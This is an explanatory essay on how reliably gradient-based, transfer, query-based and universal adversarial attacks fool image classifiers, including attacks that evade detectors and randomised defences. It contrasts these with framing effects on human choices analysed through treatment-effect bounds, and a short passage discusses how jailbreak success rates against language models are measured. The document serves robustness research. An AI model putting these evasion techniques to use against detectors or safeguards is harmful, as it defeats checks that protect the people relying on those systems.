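# The reliability of adversarial attacks on classifiers and of manipulations of human judgment

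## What is being compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial attack is a calculated change to the picture, usually small, that makes the program choose the wrong class. People's judgments also respond to things that should not matter, such as the wording of a choice whose outcomes stay the same. Someone can steer either kind of decision by altering its input, but the two methods seem to differ greatly in reliability.

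*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports results for six attacks on a Wide ResNet 28-10, a common type of neural network, used here to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The least successful attack worked on 95 percent of the images, and three worked on all of them. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people a choice between two programmes against a disease, described to some in lives saved and to others in deaths. Most people in the first group chose the certain option, while most in the second chose the gamble. The attacks therefore succeed on nearly every image, whereas rewording the question changes the majority choice but doesn't determine what any one person will choose. Part of that gap may be a real difference between classifiers and people, but part of it arises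 because researchers measured the two effects in different ways.

### Attacks on classifiers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary designs specifically to force a machine learning system into an error. A slightly narrower definition is more useful for a comparison with people: an input that an attacker has altered by optimisation, within a stated limit, so that a particular model gives a wrong output or one the attacker chose. This definition does not require the change to be invisible, or the model's answer to differ from a human's. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) stresses both points, because either requirement would make adversarial examples for humans impossible by definition.

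The stated limit is the perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$. For images, it is often the maximum change allowed in any pixel value. A budget of 4/255, for example, lets each value change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker searches within this budget for the version of the image that maximizes the model's error.

How well the search works depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which give the direction in which to nudge every pixel. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides black-box attackers, who see only the model's outputs, into those who receive a probability for every class and those who receive only the final label. It also considers an attacker who designs the whole attack on a substitute, or surrogate model, trained on the same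 data, and then tries it on the real target. Transfer is the success of an attack on a system other than the one it was designed on.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker gets the intended output. For an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, Dong and colleagues count only the images that the classifier labelled correctly beforehand:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{number of images with } C(x)=y \text{ and } C(x^{adv})\neq y}{\text{number of images with } C(x)=y}$$

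Here $C$ is the classifier, $x$ the original image, $x^{adv}$ the altered image and $y$ the true class. For a targeted attack, the measure is how many of all the images end up in the class the attacker picked.

### Biases and treatment effects

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgments from some standard, such as a rule of probability or the requirement that two descriptions of the same outcomes lead to the same choice. "Systematic" means that the departures tend to go in the same direction. Researchers usually establish this by randomly assigning many people to one of two wordings and comparing their answers. The average treatment effect is the difference in mean outcome between people who got the manipulation and comparable people who did not.

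The individual treatment effect is the difference that the manipulation makes to one person's answer, $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$, where $Y_i(1)$ is person $i$'s answer to the altered question and $Y_i(0)$ is the same person's answer to the original. In the usual experiment each person answers only one version, so one term is always missing. The researcher could ask each person both versions in turn, but by the second, the person has already thought about the problem and may remember their first answer.

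An experimenter can run an ordinary classifier on the clean image and then on the altered one, and the first run does not affect the second. The untargeted success rate therefore counts effects on individual images. It is the share of correctly labelled images that the attack caused the classifier to mislabel. The framing experiment measures the difference between two group averages. The two measurements would differ in this way even if people were exactly as easy to steer as classifiers.

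An attacker who faces one person would care about a manipulation's reliability, the probability that it produces the intended response in a given person on a given occasion. An average treatment effect does not give that probability.

### Three distinctions inside the contrast

The first result is about single cases and the second is about a group. Suppose a new wording raises the share of people who choose some option from 30 to 70 percent. This could happen because the wording changes the choices of 40 percent of people and has no effect on the other 60 percent. Such variation in individual treatment effects is called heterogeneity. Even when a group strongly favors one answer, its members' individual choices remain somewhat uncertain. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) showed 60 people pictures generated to make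 pairs of classifiers disagree, and asked which of two things each picture showed. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice with 85 to 87 percent accuracy, so about one answer in seven differed from the majority.

The same 30 and 70 percent also fit a population in which everyone is alike and the new wording raises each person's chance of choosing the option from 0.3 to 0.7. This population has no switchers or immovable people, only choice noise, which is the variation in one person's choices when the same question comes up again under the same conditions. A standard classifier has no choice noise, since it always gives the same label to the same pixels. Some defences add randomness on purpose, though, and Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who attacks such a defence to repeat each step over many random draws, so that the altered image still works on a new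 draw.

The stimuli are also produced differently. Researchers write a standard framing question once and give it to everyone, while the attacks behind the 95 to 100 percent figures are computed separately for each image, against the same model that will classify it. Elsayed and colleagues similarly observe that biases and optical illusions do not generally look like small changes to natural images and are not produced by optimising against a model's error. A psychologist who keeps whichever wording did best in pilot tests has optimised a little, but against the average of a group. The closest machine counterpart of the framing question is a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The closest human counterpart of the per-image attack would be a wording worked out for one person from detailed knowledge of that person.

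The manipulator could also change such a wording as the person reacts to it. A manipulation is closed-loop if the manipulator revises it in response to the target's reactions, and open-loop if it is fixed in advance. The framing question is open-loop. An attack that queries its target and adjusts is closed-loop, at least while the attacker is designing it.

### Baselines and budgets

A success rate means little unless one knows how often the target would have given the same response anyway. Suppose 60 percent of people would pick an option unprompted and 70 percent pick it after a nudge. The nudge's raw success rate is 70 percent, but its average treatment effect is ten percentage points. Dong and colleagues' formula for untargeted attacks excludes cases that were already going the attacker's way. Applied here, it gives a success rate of 25 percent (10 of the remaining 40), provided that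 the nudge pushed nobody away from the option.

In one condition, Elsayed and colleagues offered viewers two wrong labels, which set a baseline of 0.5 for a perturbation with no effect. To test whether an altered image worked because of the perturbation's particular pattern or merely because the image was worse, they also added the same perturbation upside down. On two classifiers that they had not used to design the attack, the upright perturbations succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time, while the flipped ones changed the label on fewer than 1.5 percent of images.

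A lack of such controls has caused problems in work on language models. A jailbreak is a prompt or a change of settings that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares a jailbreak's success rate to a survival rate in a clinical trial. Both rates estimate a quantity in a population, and a comparison between treatment and control is sound only if it measures the same quantity in both groups. In one evaluation the paper discusses, between 31 and 52 percent of 160 supposedly harmful prompts "succeeded" without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Many of the prompts turned out to be harmless.

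The number of tries matters just as much. If a single try works with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries works with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A prompt that works 1 percent of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison had reported 89 percent success for a method scored on the best of 392 responses and 31 percent for a rival scored on one response per prompt. In their own test, they sampled each unmodified prompt 50 times at a high randomness setting and reached 83 percent success on a model for which the original evaluation had reported 31 percent with a single try. The two studies used different judges of success, however. The formula's assumption of independent tries is reasonable for fresh samples from a language model but much less so for a person who remembers earlier attempts.

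A success rate should also be reported with the attack's budget, the limit on how much it may change the input. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a limit, any attack should succeed 100 percent of the time, since it could replace the picture with one of something else. Researchers sometimes choose the budget by its effect. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) raises it from zero until the accuracy of an undefended model first drops below 1 percent. Near-total success against that model then follows from the choice of budget and is no longer a finding. Other studies report the median size of the change needed to alter the label, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists this mixture of criteria among the obstacles to comparing attacks.

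Even at a stated budget, attacks succeed on "nearly every image" only when the classifier has no defence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, pushes nearly all models that lack special training below 10 percent accuracy. Reznik and colleagues used four classifiers with adversarial training, meaning that developers had trained them on attacked images. At a budget of 4/255, these kept 42 to 62 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, down from 71 to 80 percent on clean images. By the formula above, the attack made each model misclassify roughly 22 to 41 percent of the images it had labelled correctly.

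Framing experiments also have a budget for changing the input, though it is unwritten. Experimenters may change the wording of a question but not the outcomes it describes, which rules out bribes, threats and lies about the consequences. The distance between two images can be given as a number, such as 4/255, but the distance between two wordings has no unit, so there is no obvious way to hold the budget equal across the two kinds of experiment.

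### Candidate explanations

Six differences between the classifier and the person could account for what remains of the gap.

The most obvious difference is access, since an attacker with white-box access has every parameter of the classifier and nobody has a person's. How much less often attacks succeed without that access varies a good deal between settings. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, found that AutoAttack almost always succeeded on the undefended models it was computed for. When they tested the altered images on other models, average success was 33.6 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 90.1 percent on CIFAR-100, where the images were smaller and the attack had a larger budget. Their own attack transferred to the other ImageNet models 74.5 percent of the time.

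A classifier's parameters also stay fixed during an attack, and the attacker can query it without limit. Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for black-box attacks to need more than 100,000 queries. No person will answer that many versions of a question, and a person changes while answering them.

Random variation in a person's choices could limit the reliability of any manipulation that shifts the odds of a choice without removing that variation. The manipulator would also learn little from a single answer about whether a change of wording had helped.

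People may notice that somebody is steering them. Programs can similarly detect altered images, but the usual success rate for attacks does not measure this. The 2021 table that gives AutoAttack a 100 percent success rate on CIFAR-10 also includes results for such programs. They missed at most 7 percent of the images altered by AutoAttack, but between 41 and 55 percent of those altered by two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

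Adaptation is a change in how the target responds after earlier attempts. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, object that most research on attacks assumes a decision-maker who does not adapt and counts only changed predictions. On their reading of the literature, people often hesitate to use an AI system again after a few conspicuous errors, so an attack that causes such errors loses its influence on their decisions. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors.

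Finally, part of the gap may come from how success is measured. Studies of attacks on classifiers count changed labels, often using the best of many attempts on each image, while studies of human judgment report the shift in an average after a single attempt. If this difference explained most of the gap, scoring both by the same rule would shrink it, even with the same classifiers and people.

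## A gradient attack on a fixed image classifier

Someone who attacks an ordinary image classifier has nearly every advantage on that list: full access, a fixed target, no noise and no detector. Success rates close to 100 percent come from this setting. Researchers have removed these advantages, mostly one at a time, and their results give some idea of how much each one matters.

### How the gradient directs the attack

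A classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel values and produces a score for each class. A loss function turns the scores into one number, which is small when the correct class scores well above the others and grows as other classes score higher than it. During training, software calculates how quickly the loss would change with each of the classifier's parameters, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The same method can calculate how quickly the loss would change with each pixel value. The list of these rates is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for the image and $y$ for the correct class. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

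Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step version, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the whole budget $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$$

A linear score shows why a small budget can be enough. Suppose a program adds up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and chooses one class if the total is positive and another if it is negative. The attacker may change each input by 0.01. Changing a single input moves the score by only 0.0001. But if the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, all the contributions add up:

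$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.0001 = 0.01$, a hundred times smaller than with chosen signs. An image with a score of 0.5 is safe from random disturbances of this size, because flipping it would take a shift of fifty standard deviations. The chosen disturbance shifts the score by 1, which is enough to flip it. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image.

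The attacker doesn't need to know every sign. If a share $q$ of the signs is right, the shift in the score is $2q-1$. Getting 75 percent right moves the score by 0.5, and getting 55 percent right still moves it by 0.1, ten times as much as random signs would.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. A budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. That budget is large by later standards, though people can still read the digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 percent of altered digits at the same budget. Another network misclassified 87 percent of altered CIFAR-10 photographs and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6 percent.

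Deep networks are not linear, and whether the linear argument explains their weakness is disputed. Many consist of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight path from an image to its altered version and found that it crossed many of these pieces, generally more than a path in a random direction did. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near an image. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measured the score of the attacker's chosen class along such paths and found that it rose in nearly a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. The example above would then be a roughly correct explanation of why small changes add up, but a gradient computed at the original image would become less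 accurate farther from that image.

### Taking many small steps

The obvious remedy is to recompute the gradient along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, the standard test. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size $\alpha$ by the sign rule, and pulls any pixel value that has gone over the limit back to it. Then the attacker computes a new gradient and repeats:

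$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ means pulling the values back. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.2 percent accuracy and a budget of 8/255, the one-step method reduced accuracy to 32.7 percent and twenty steps reduced it to 3.5 percent. The success rates were therefore about 66 and 96 percent, assuming neither attack accidentally corrected a mistake. Both tests used the same network and budget, so the thirty-point difference comes entirely from the quality of the search.

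Because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, Mądry and colleagues tested whether such a search often gets stuck at a low one. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and it reached peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. An attacker's success therefore depends little on the starting point, which explains much of why the attack works on almost every image and not merely on average.

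Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around and looked for the smallest change that puts an image into a class of the attacker's choice. Their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $t$ the chosen class and $Z$ the list of class scores. The function $f$ is positive while some other class leads and stops falling once the chosen class leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets how much the attacker cares about success relative to the size of the change, and the program finds a suitable value by repeated trials. With randomly chosen target classes, the attack succeeded on 100 percent of images in three collections. On ImageNet, the one-step method managed 2 percent.

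Carlini and Wagner set no limit on how much a successful attack could change an image, but the changes were small. When they minimised the largest change to any pixel value, that change averaged about 0.006 on ImageNet, or one and a half steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

They also used the attack on a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. Their attack succeeded every time. The defence had made the network's scores roughly a hundred times larger, which made many gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Earlier attacks mostly failed because they relied on those gradients, but the network was still easy to fool, although the average change needed on CIFAR-10 grew from 0.33 to 0.60 in Euclidean length. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attack was poor rather than that the target is hard to move.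 The same applies to a manipulation of people that nobody has tried very hard to optimise.

Attackers use gradients against language models too, although they have to swap whole pieces of text, since a word has no brightness to nudge.

### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can't see a network's parameters can design the attack on a surrogate network. Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. When the surrogate was a second copy of the target, trained separately from a different random start, the target's accuracy fell to 0.0 percent, so having the real parameters could not have made the attack more effective. With a smaller surrogate, the target's accuracy was 10.9 percent. With a surrogate of the same design trained on attacked images, it was 79.7 percent, so the attack's success rate was only about 16 percent.

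The choice of surrogate matters this much because the attack works only to the extent that the surrogate's gradient agrees with the target's. Mądry and colleagues found that the gradients of two separately trained ordinary networks were partly aligned, and that training against attacks reduced the alignment. The linear example suggests that partial alignment can be enough to fool the target. An attacker can also improve the odds by aiming well past the point where the surrogate changes its answer. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that raising $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's attack makes its images transfer better.

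The 0.0 percent is a best case, though, because the attacker had the same training data and design. For attackers without these advantages, the averages of 33.6 and 90.1 percent that Kouni and colleagues reported for AutoAttack on unseen models are a better guide.

The attacker can instead query the target itself. If the program returns its scores, the attacker can change one input, see which way the score moves, and go on to the next. In the linear example, this takes 10,001 queries, including one for the starting score, and gives the sign of every weight. For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, a single gradient would take about 268,000 queries, and an attack with many steps needs a new gradient at each step.

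Testing inputs in groups takes fewer queries than testing them individually, but it moves the score less. Suppose the attacker splits the 10,000 inputs into 100 groups, draws a random pattern of increases and decreases for each group, and tries the patterns one by one, reversing any that move the score the wrong way. Each group then contributes about 0.0008, and together they move the score by 0.08. About a hundred queries therefore produce eight times the effect of random signs. With 2,500 groups of four the shift is about 0.38, and with 10,000 groups of one it is the full 1.

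This search relies on exact readings. If each score came with a random error of 0.01, the attacker would have to repeat each of those hundred readings about 600 times to reduce the error to half the effect being measured. A person whose choices vary from one occasion to the next would pose the same difficulty. Programs that return only a label are harder still to attack, because a small step doesn't change the label unless the image is already at the border between two classes. These difficulties make it less surprising that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Lacking gradients therefore mostly means needing more queries, though a limit on their number could stop the attack.

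### One pattern for all images

All of these attacks compute a separate change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would work on all images. Their program starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images. Whenever the pattern fails to change an image's label, the program computes the smallest addition that would change it, adds this to the pattern, and trims the result to the budget. It repeats its pass through the set until the pattern changes enough labels.

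"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes patterns built from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 50,000 new ones. Each pattern changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Across six networks, the patterns changed between 78 and 94 percent of the labels. In a comparison on one network, the universal pattern changed 85 percent of labels, while random patterns of the same magnitude changed 10 percent. Using one pattern for all images, instead of calculating one for each, therefore makes the attack only slightly less reliable. The attacker loses control over the result, however, because the pattern moves most images to a few labels.

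One pattern can work on many images because the directions that fool the network on different images overlap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the best attack direction for many images and found that most of these lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the top 100 shared directions changed the network's labels for 38 percent of new images, without further optimisation.

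An important difference between such a pattern and a framing question, though, is that the pattern is applied to many images but only one classifier, whereas the question is put to many different people. A closer match would be a single pattern used on networks it was not built for. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested all 30 such pairings of their six networks, and the patterns changed between 39 and 74 percent of labels, about 52 percent on average. That is far from "nearly every image", even though the networks were similar and had no defenses against the attack. A good part of the reliability of these attacks seems to come from building each one for the specific target it will be used on.

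### Noise in the target

Developers can make a classifier less predictable by adding randomness, for example by shifting each image slightly before the network reads it. The usual way to attack these classifiers is expectation over transformation, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced. The attacker computes the gradient for many random draws and follows the average, which tends to cancel the effects specific to one draw and keep what the draws have in common. The paper applied the method to random camera positions to make physical objects that fooled classifiers from a wide range of viewpoints.

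On the reported figures, at least one random defence remains useful against attacks that average over its randomness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a randomised network that kept 76.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 draws. The best earlier result it cites for a random defence is 71.3 percent. The new figure deserves some caution because the developers ran the tests themselves with a standard attack, and defensive distillation also looked strong until somebody built an attack for it.

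For one kind of noise there is a proof, which no cleverer attack can overturn. In randomised smoothing, the program adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and gives the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the most common class wins with probability $p_A$ and all the others together have $1-p_A$, no change of Euclidean length below

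$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the final answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It gives the number of standard deviations below which a share $p_A$ of the bell curve lies. For $p_A = 0.9$ that number is 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 could alter a single value by 0.64. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, it would alter each value by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The noise is hundreds of times larger than this change.

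In the linear example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every input gives the score the same standard deviation, so an image with a score of 0.64 gets the right class in 90 percent of noisy runs. An attack with the full budget of 0.01 per input has a Euclidean length of 1, which is outside the guaranteed radius. It lowers the score to −0.36, so the right class comes up in only 24 percent of runs and the final answer changes. An attack with half the budget has a length of 0.5, which is within the radius. It lowers the score to 0.14, but the right class still comes up in 61 percent of runs, so the final answer stays the same.

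However, the guarantee covers only the majority answer across many noisy runs. In the half-budget case, the chance of error on any single run rose from 10 to 39 percent. The theorem doesn't protect a noisy target that answers only once, and even a change inside the radius can considerably shift that target's odds of error.

The protection is also limited to small changes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct answer for 49 percent of images against changes of length 0.5, but for only 12 percent against changes of length 3. To reach even 12 percent, they had to add more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67 to 44 percent. They also proved that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone. An attack beyond it may or may not succeed.

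### Detectors

A detector instead leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to reject altered images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against attackers who were unaware of the detector, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew how it had been trained but couldn't see the trained detector.

One detector was a digit classifier with an additional class for "altered". It caught 98.5 percent of the altered images made by attackers who were unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on this classifier with a wrong digit as the target, which ruled out the "altered" class. The attack succeeded on every image, but the average change had to grow about 10 percent, from 2.05 to 2.26 in Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector was weak even against unaware attackers, since it could catch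 70 percent of altered images only by also rejecting 40 percent of ordinary ones.

All ten detectors failed against an attack designed for them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. When the detector's parameters were secret, the attacker could train a copy on other data and rely on attacks against the copy transferring to the original. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) draws several lessons from this work, including that randomness can increase how much an attacker must change an image and that developers should report false alarms along with detections.

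High detection rates against standard attacks are therefore weak evidence that a detector is reliable. The detectors that missed at most 7 percent of AutoAttack's images faced an attack that did not try to evade them. An attacker who can examine a detector can search for images that also evade it, using a moderately larger budget. This depends on the attacker being able to rehearse. In these tests, attackers could try images in private until one got through, and failed attempts alerted nobody.

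### Classifiers trained to resist

The most successful practical defence, adversarial training, changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as a contest:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner part, the attacker searches the allowed set $S$ for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developers search for parameters that keep the average loss low under these worst-case changes.

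Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with the one-step method, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The result depends heavily on which attack the developers train against, as Mądry and colleagues found when they trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Under the one-step attack | Under 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
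| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against the many-step attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row looked immune to the attack it had trained on, but a stronger attack, using a better search, fooled it on every image. Only training against the stronger attack gave protection that carried over to other attacks, and this training also lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight percentage points.

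Later models do better. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such defences, tests them with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at a budget of 8/255, the newest from 2024. RobustBench gives a 2019 model 59.5 percent accuracy under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), which copied some of the leaderboard's entries in March 2026, lists a 2021 model at 66.1 percent, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists two 2023 models at 70.7 and 71.1 percent. The leader should be at least slightly above both, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues first and the 70.7 percent model fifth.

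The 2021 model labels 88.7 percent of clean images correctly, so AutoAttack succeeds on about a quarter of those. It fails on the rest even though the attacker has all the parameters, a target that never changes, exact answers and no detector to avoid. Full access to a fixed target is therefore not enough for near-certain success at this budget, because the target must also be as sensitive to small changes as an ordinarily trained classifier.

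## One framing problem and what it says about one person

Unlike a test on a classifier, the disease problem compares two separate groups, and its published percentages fit very different accounts of how the wording affected each person.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used short questionnaires to ask students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. In the lives-saved wording, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the deaths wording, 400 people die for certain under one programme, and the other has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. The outcomes are the same, but 72 percent of the 152 students who read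 about lives saved chose the sure option, compared with 22 percent of the 155 who read about deaths. The average treatment effect is therefore 50 percentage points.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain then seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, and losing 400 for certain seems worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600. Discussing a similar pair of money gambles, Tversky and Kahneman say that the theory predicts a shift in the group but not a reversal in every individual. Someone with a strong enough preference for one option can keep it under both framings.

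Anyone who guessed each student's choice from the wording alone would have been right for about 75 percent of the students. But some of those students would have made the same choice under either wording.

### Two possible answers, one of them observed

Statisticians call a person's answers to the two wordings potential outcomes. We can't observe both, a limit that Holland (1986) calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. One way around it is to try both conditions in turn, which Holland says requires two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response doesn't depend on when the trial takes place, and causal transience means that the earlier trial doesn't affect the later response. Both are reasonable for a light switch. But if the light has been flickering on its own, seeing it come on after someone flicks the switch is much weaker evidence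 that the switch turned it on. A person with noisy choices is like the flickering light, and a person who remembers the disease problem from the first trial also violates causal transience.

Holland also considers the assumption that the effect is the same for everyone, which would make the average apply to each person. He warns that if effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit of interest, however carefully researchers estimate it. In the disease problem, the effect cannot be the same for everyone if each student has a fixed answer to each wording. If the sure option counts as 1 and the gamble as 0, each student's effect is −1, 0 or 1, so the 50-point average, which is 0.5 on this scale, must come from students with different effects.

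### What mixtures fit the data

With fixed answers there are only four kinds of student. Let $a$ be the share who choose the sure option under both wordings, $g$ the share who gamble under both, $s$ the share who switch in the direction the theory predicts, and $r$ the share who switch in the opposite direction. If the two groups of students were comparable,

$$a+s=0.72, \qquad a+r=0.22, \qquad a+s+r+g=1.$$

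Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $s-r=0.50$. Since $r$ cannot be more than 0.22, $s$ must be between 0.50 and 0.72. These are the two extremes:

| Choice when reading about lives saved | Choice when reading about deaths | Share with no reverse switching | Share with the most reverse switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | Sure option | 22% | 0% |
| Sure option | Gamble | 50% | 72% |
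| Gamble | Sure option | 0% | 22% |
| Gamble | Gamble | 28% | 6% |

Both mixtures produce exactly the published percentages. With about 150 students per group, the 50-point difference has a margin of error of roughly ten points. A larger sample would reduce that margin but would not help distinguish the two mixtures.

For any two percentages $p_1$ and $p_0$, the same argument gives

$$\max(p_1-p_0,\,0)\;\le\; s\;\le\;\min(p_1,\,1-p_0).$$

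This is a case of the Fréchet inequalities, which *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) states for outcomes with any number of values. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) stresses that random assignment cannot narrow such bounds, because it gives no information about which answers occur together in the same person. The paper adds that reality would have to be quite extreme to reach either bound.

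Another problem in Tversky and Kahneman's article gives an example of the missing information, because the same 150 people made both choices. Of these people, 84 percent chose a sure gain over a gamble, and 87 percent chose a gamble over a sure loss. From these figures alone, the share who did both could be anywhere from 71 to 84 percent. It was 73 percent, which is what one would expect if the two choices were unrelated (0.84 × 0.87 = 0.73). So people who followed the predicted pattern in one choice were apparently no more likely to follow it in the other.

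The bounds also let us score the disease problem like an attack on a classifier. Suppose a manipulator wants people to gamble and uses the deaths wording. The untargeted success rate would count only the 72 percent of students who would otherwise have chosen the sure option. The wording turns between 50/72 and 72/72 of them, or 69 to 100 percent. The success rate could therefore be as high as that of the best attacks on undefended networks. At 100 percent, however, the deaths wording would also turn 22 percent of all students away from the gamble they would otherwise have chosen. The success rate leaves them out, just as it leaves out images on which an attack accidentally corrects the classifier's mistake.

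Smaller average effects are compatible with an even wider range of success rates. If a persuasive message raises support for a policy from 50 to 55 percent, it has won over at least 5 percent of people and at most 50 percent, in which case it has also driven away 45 percent. By the rule used for classifiers, its success rate among people who didn't already support the policy is anywhere from 10 to 100 percent.

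Information about the people can narrow these bounds considerably. *What's the Harm?* (2022) computes the bounds separately for people with the same known characteristics and then combines them. Suppose that half of the audience belongs to a party whose support rises from 90 to 92 percent, and the other half to a party whose support rises from 10 to 18 percent. Overall support still rises from 50 to 55 percent. But the message can have won over at most 10 percent of the first party, since everyone else already supported the policy, and at most 18 percent of the second, since only 18 percent support it afterwards. Across the whole audience, it has won over between 5 and 14 percent of people and driven away at most 9 percent. The bounds are narrower when the researcher can better predict what people would have said without the message.

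### If the answers are partly random

Choice noise could produce the same percentages without any fixed answers if every student had a 0.72 chance of choosing the sure option after reading about lives saved and a 0.22 chance after reading about deaths. If each student's two answers were independent, 56 percent of students (0.72 × 0.78) would switch in the predicted direction and 6 percent (0.28 × 0.22) in the opposite one. Both figures are within the bounds, but the 6 percent would be different students on another day, because no student would have a stable tendency to switch in the opposite direction.

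If answers are random, the bounds apply to pairs of answers, not to kinds of people. The change of wording might alter the odds for everyone or for only half of the students. It could even push almost half of them very slightly the wrong way, if it had a total effect on the rest. The 22 percent limit now applies only to how far the wording pushes people the wrong way, averaged over the whole group, and not to how many people it pushes that way.

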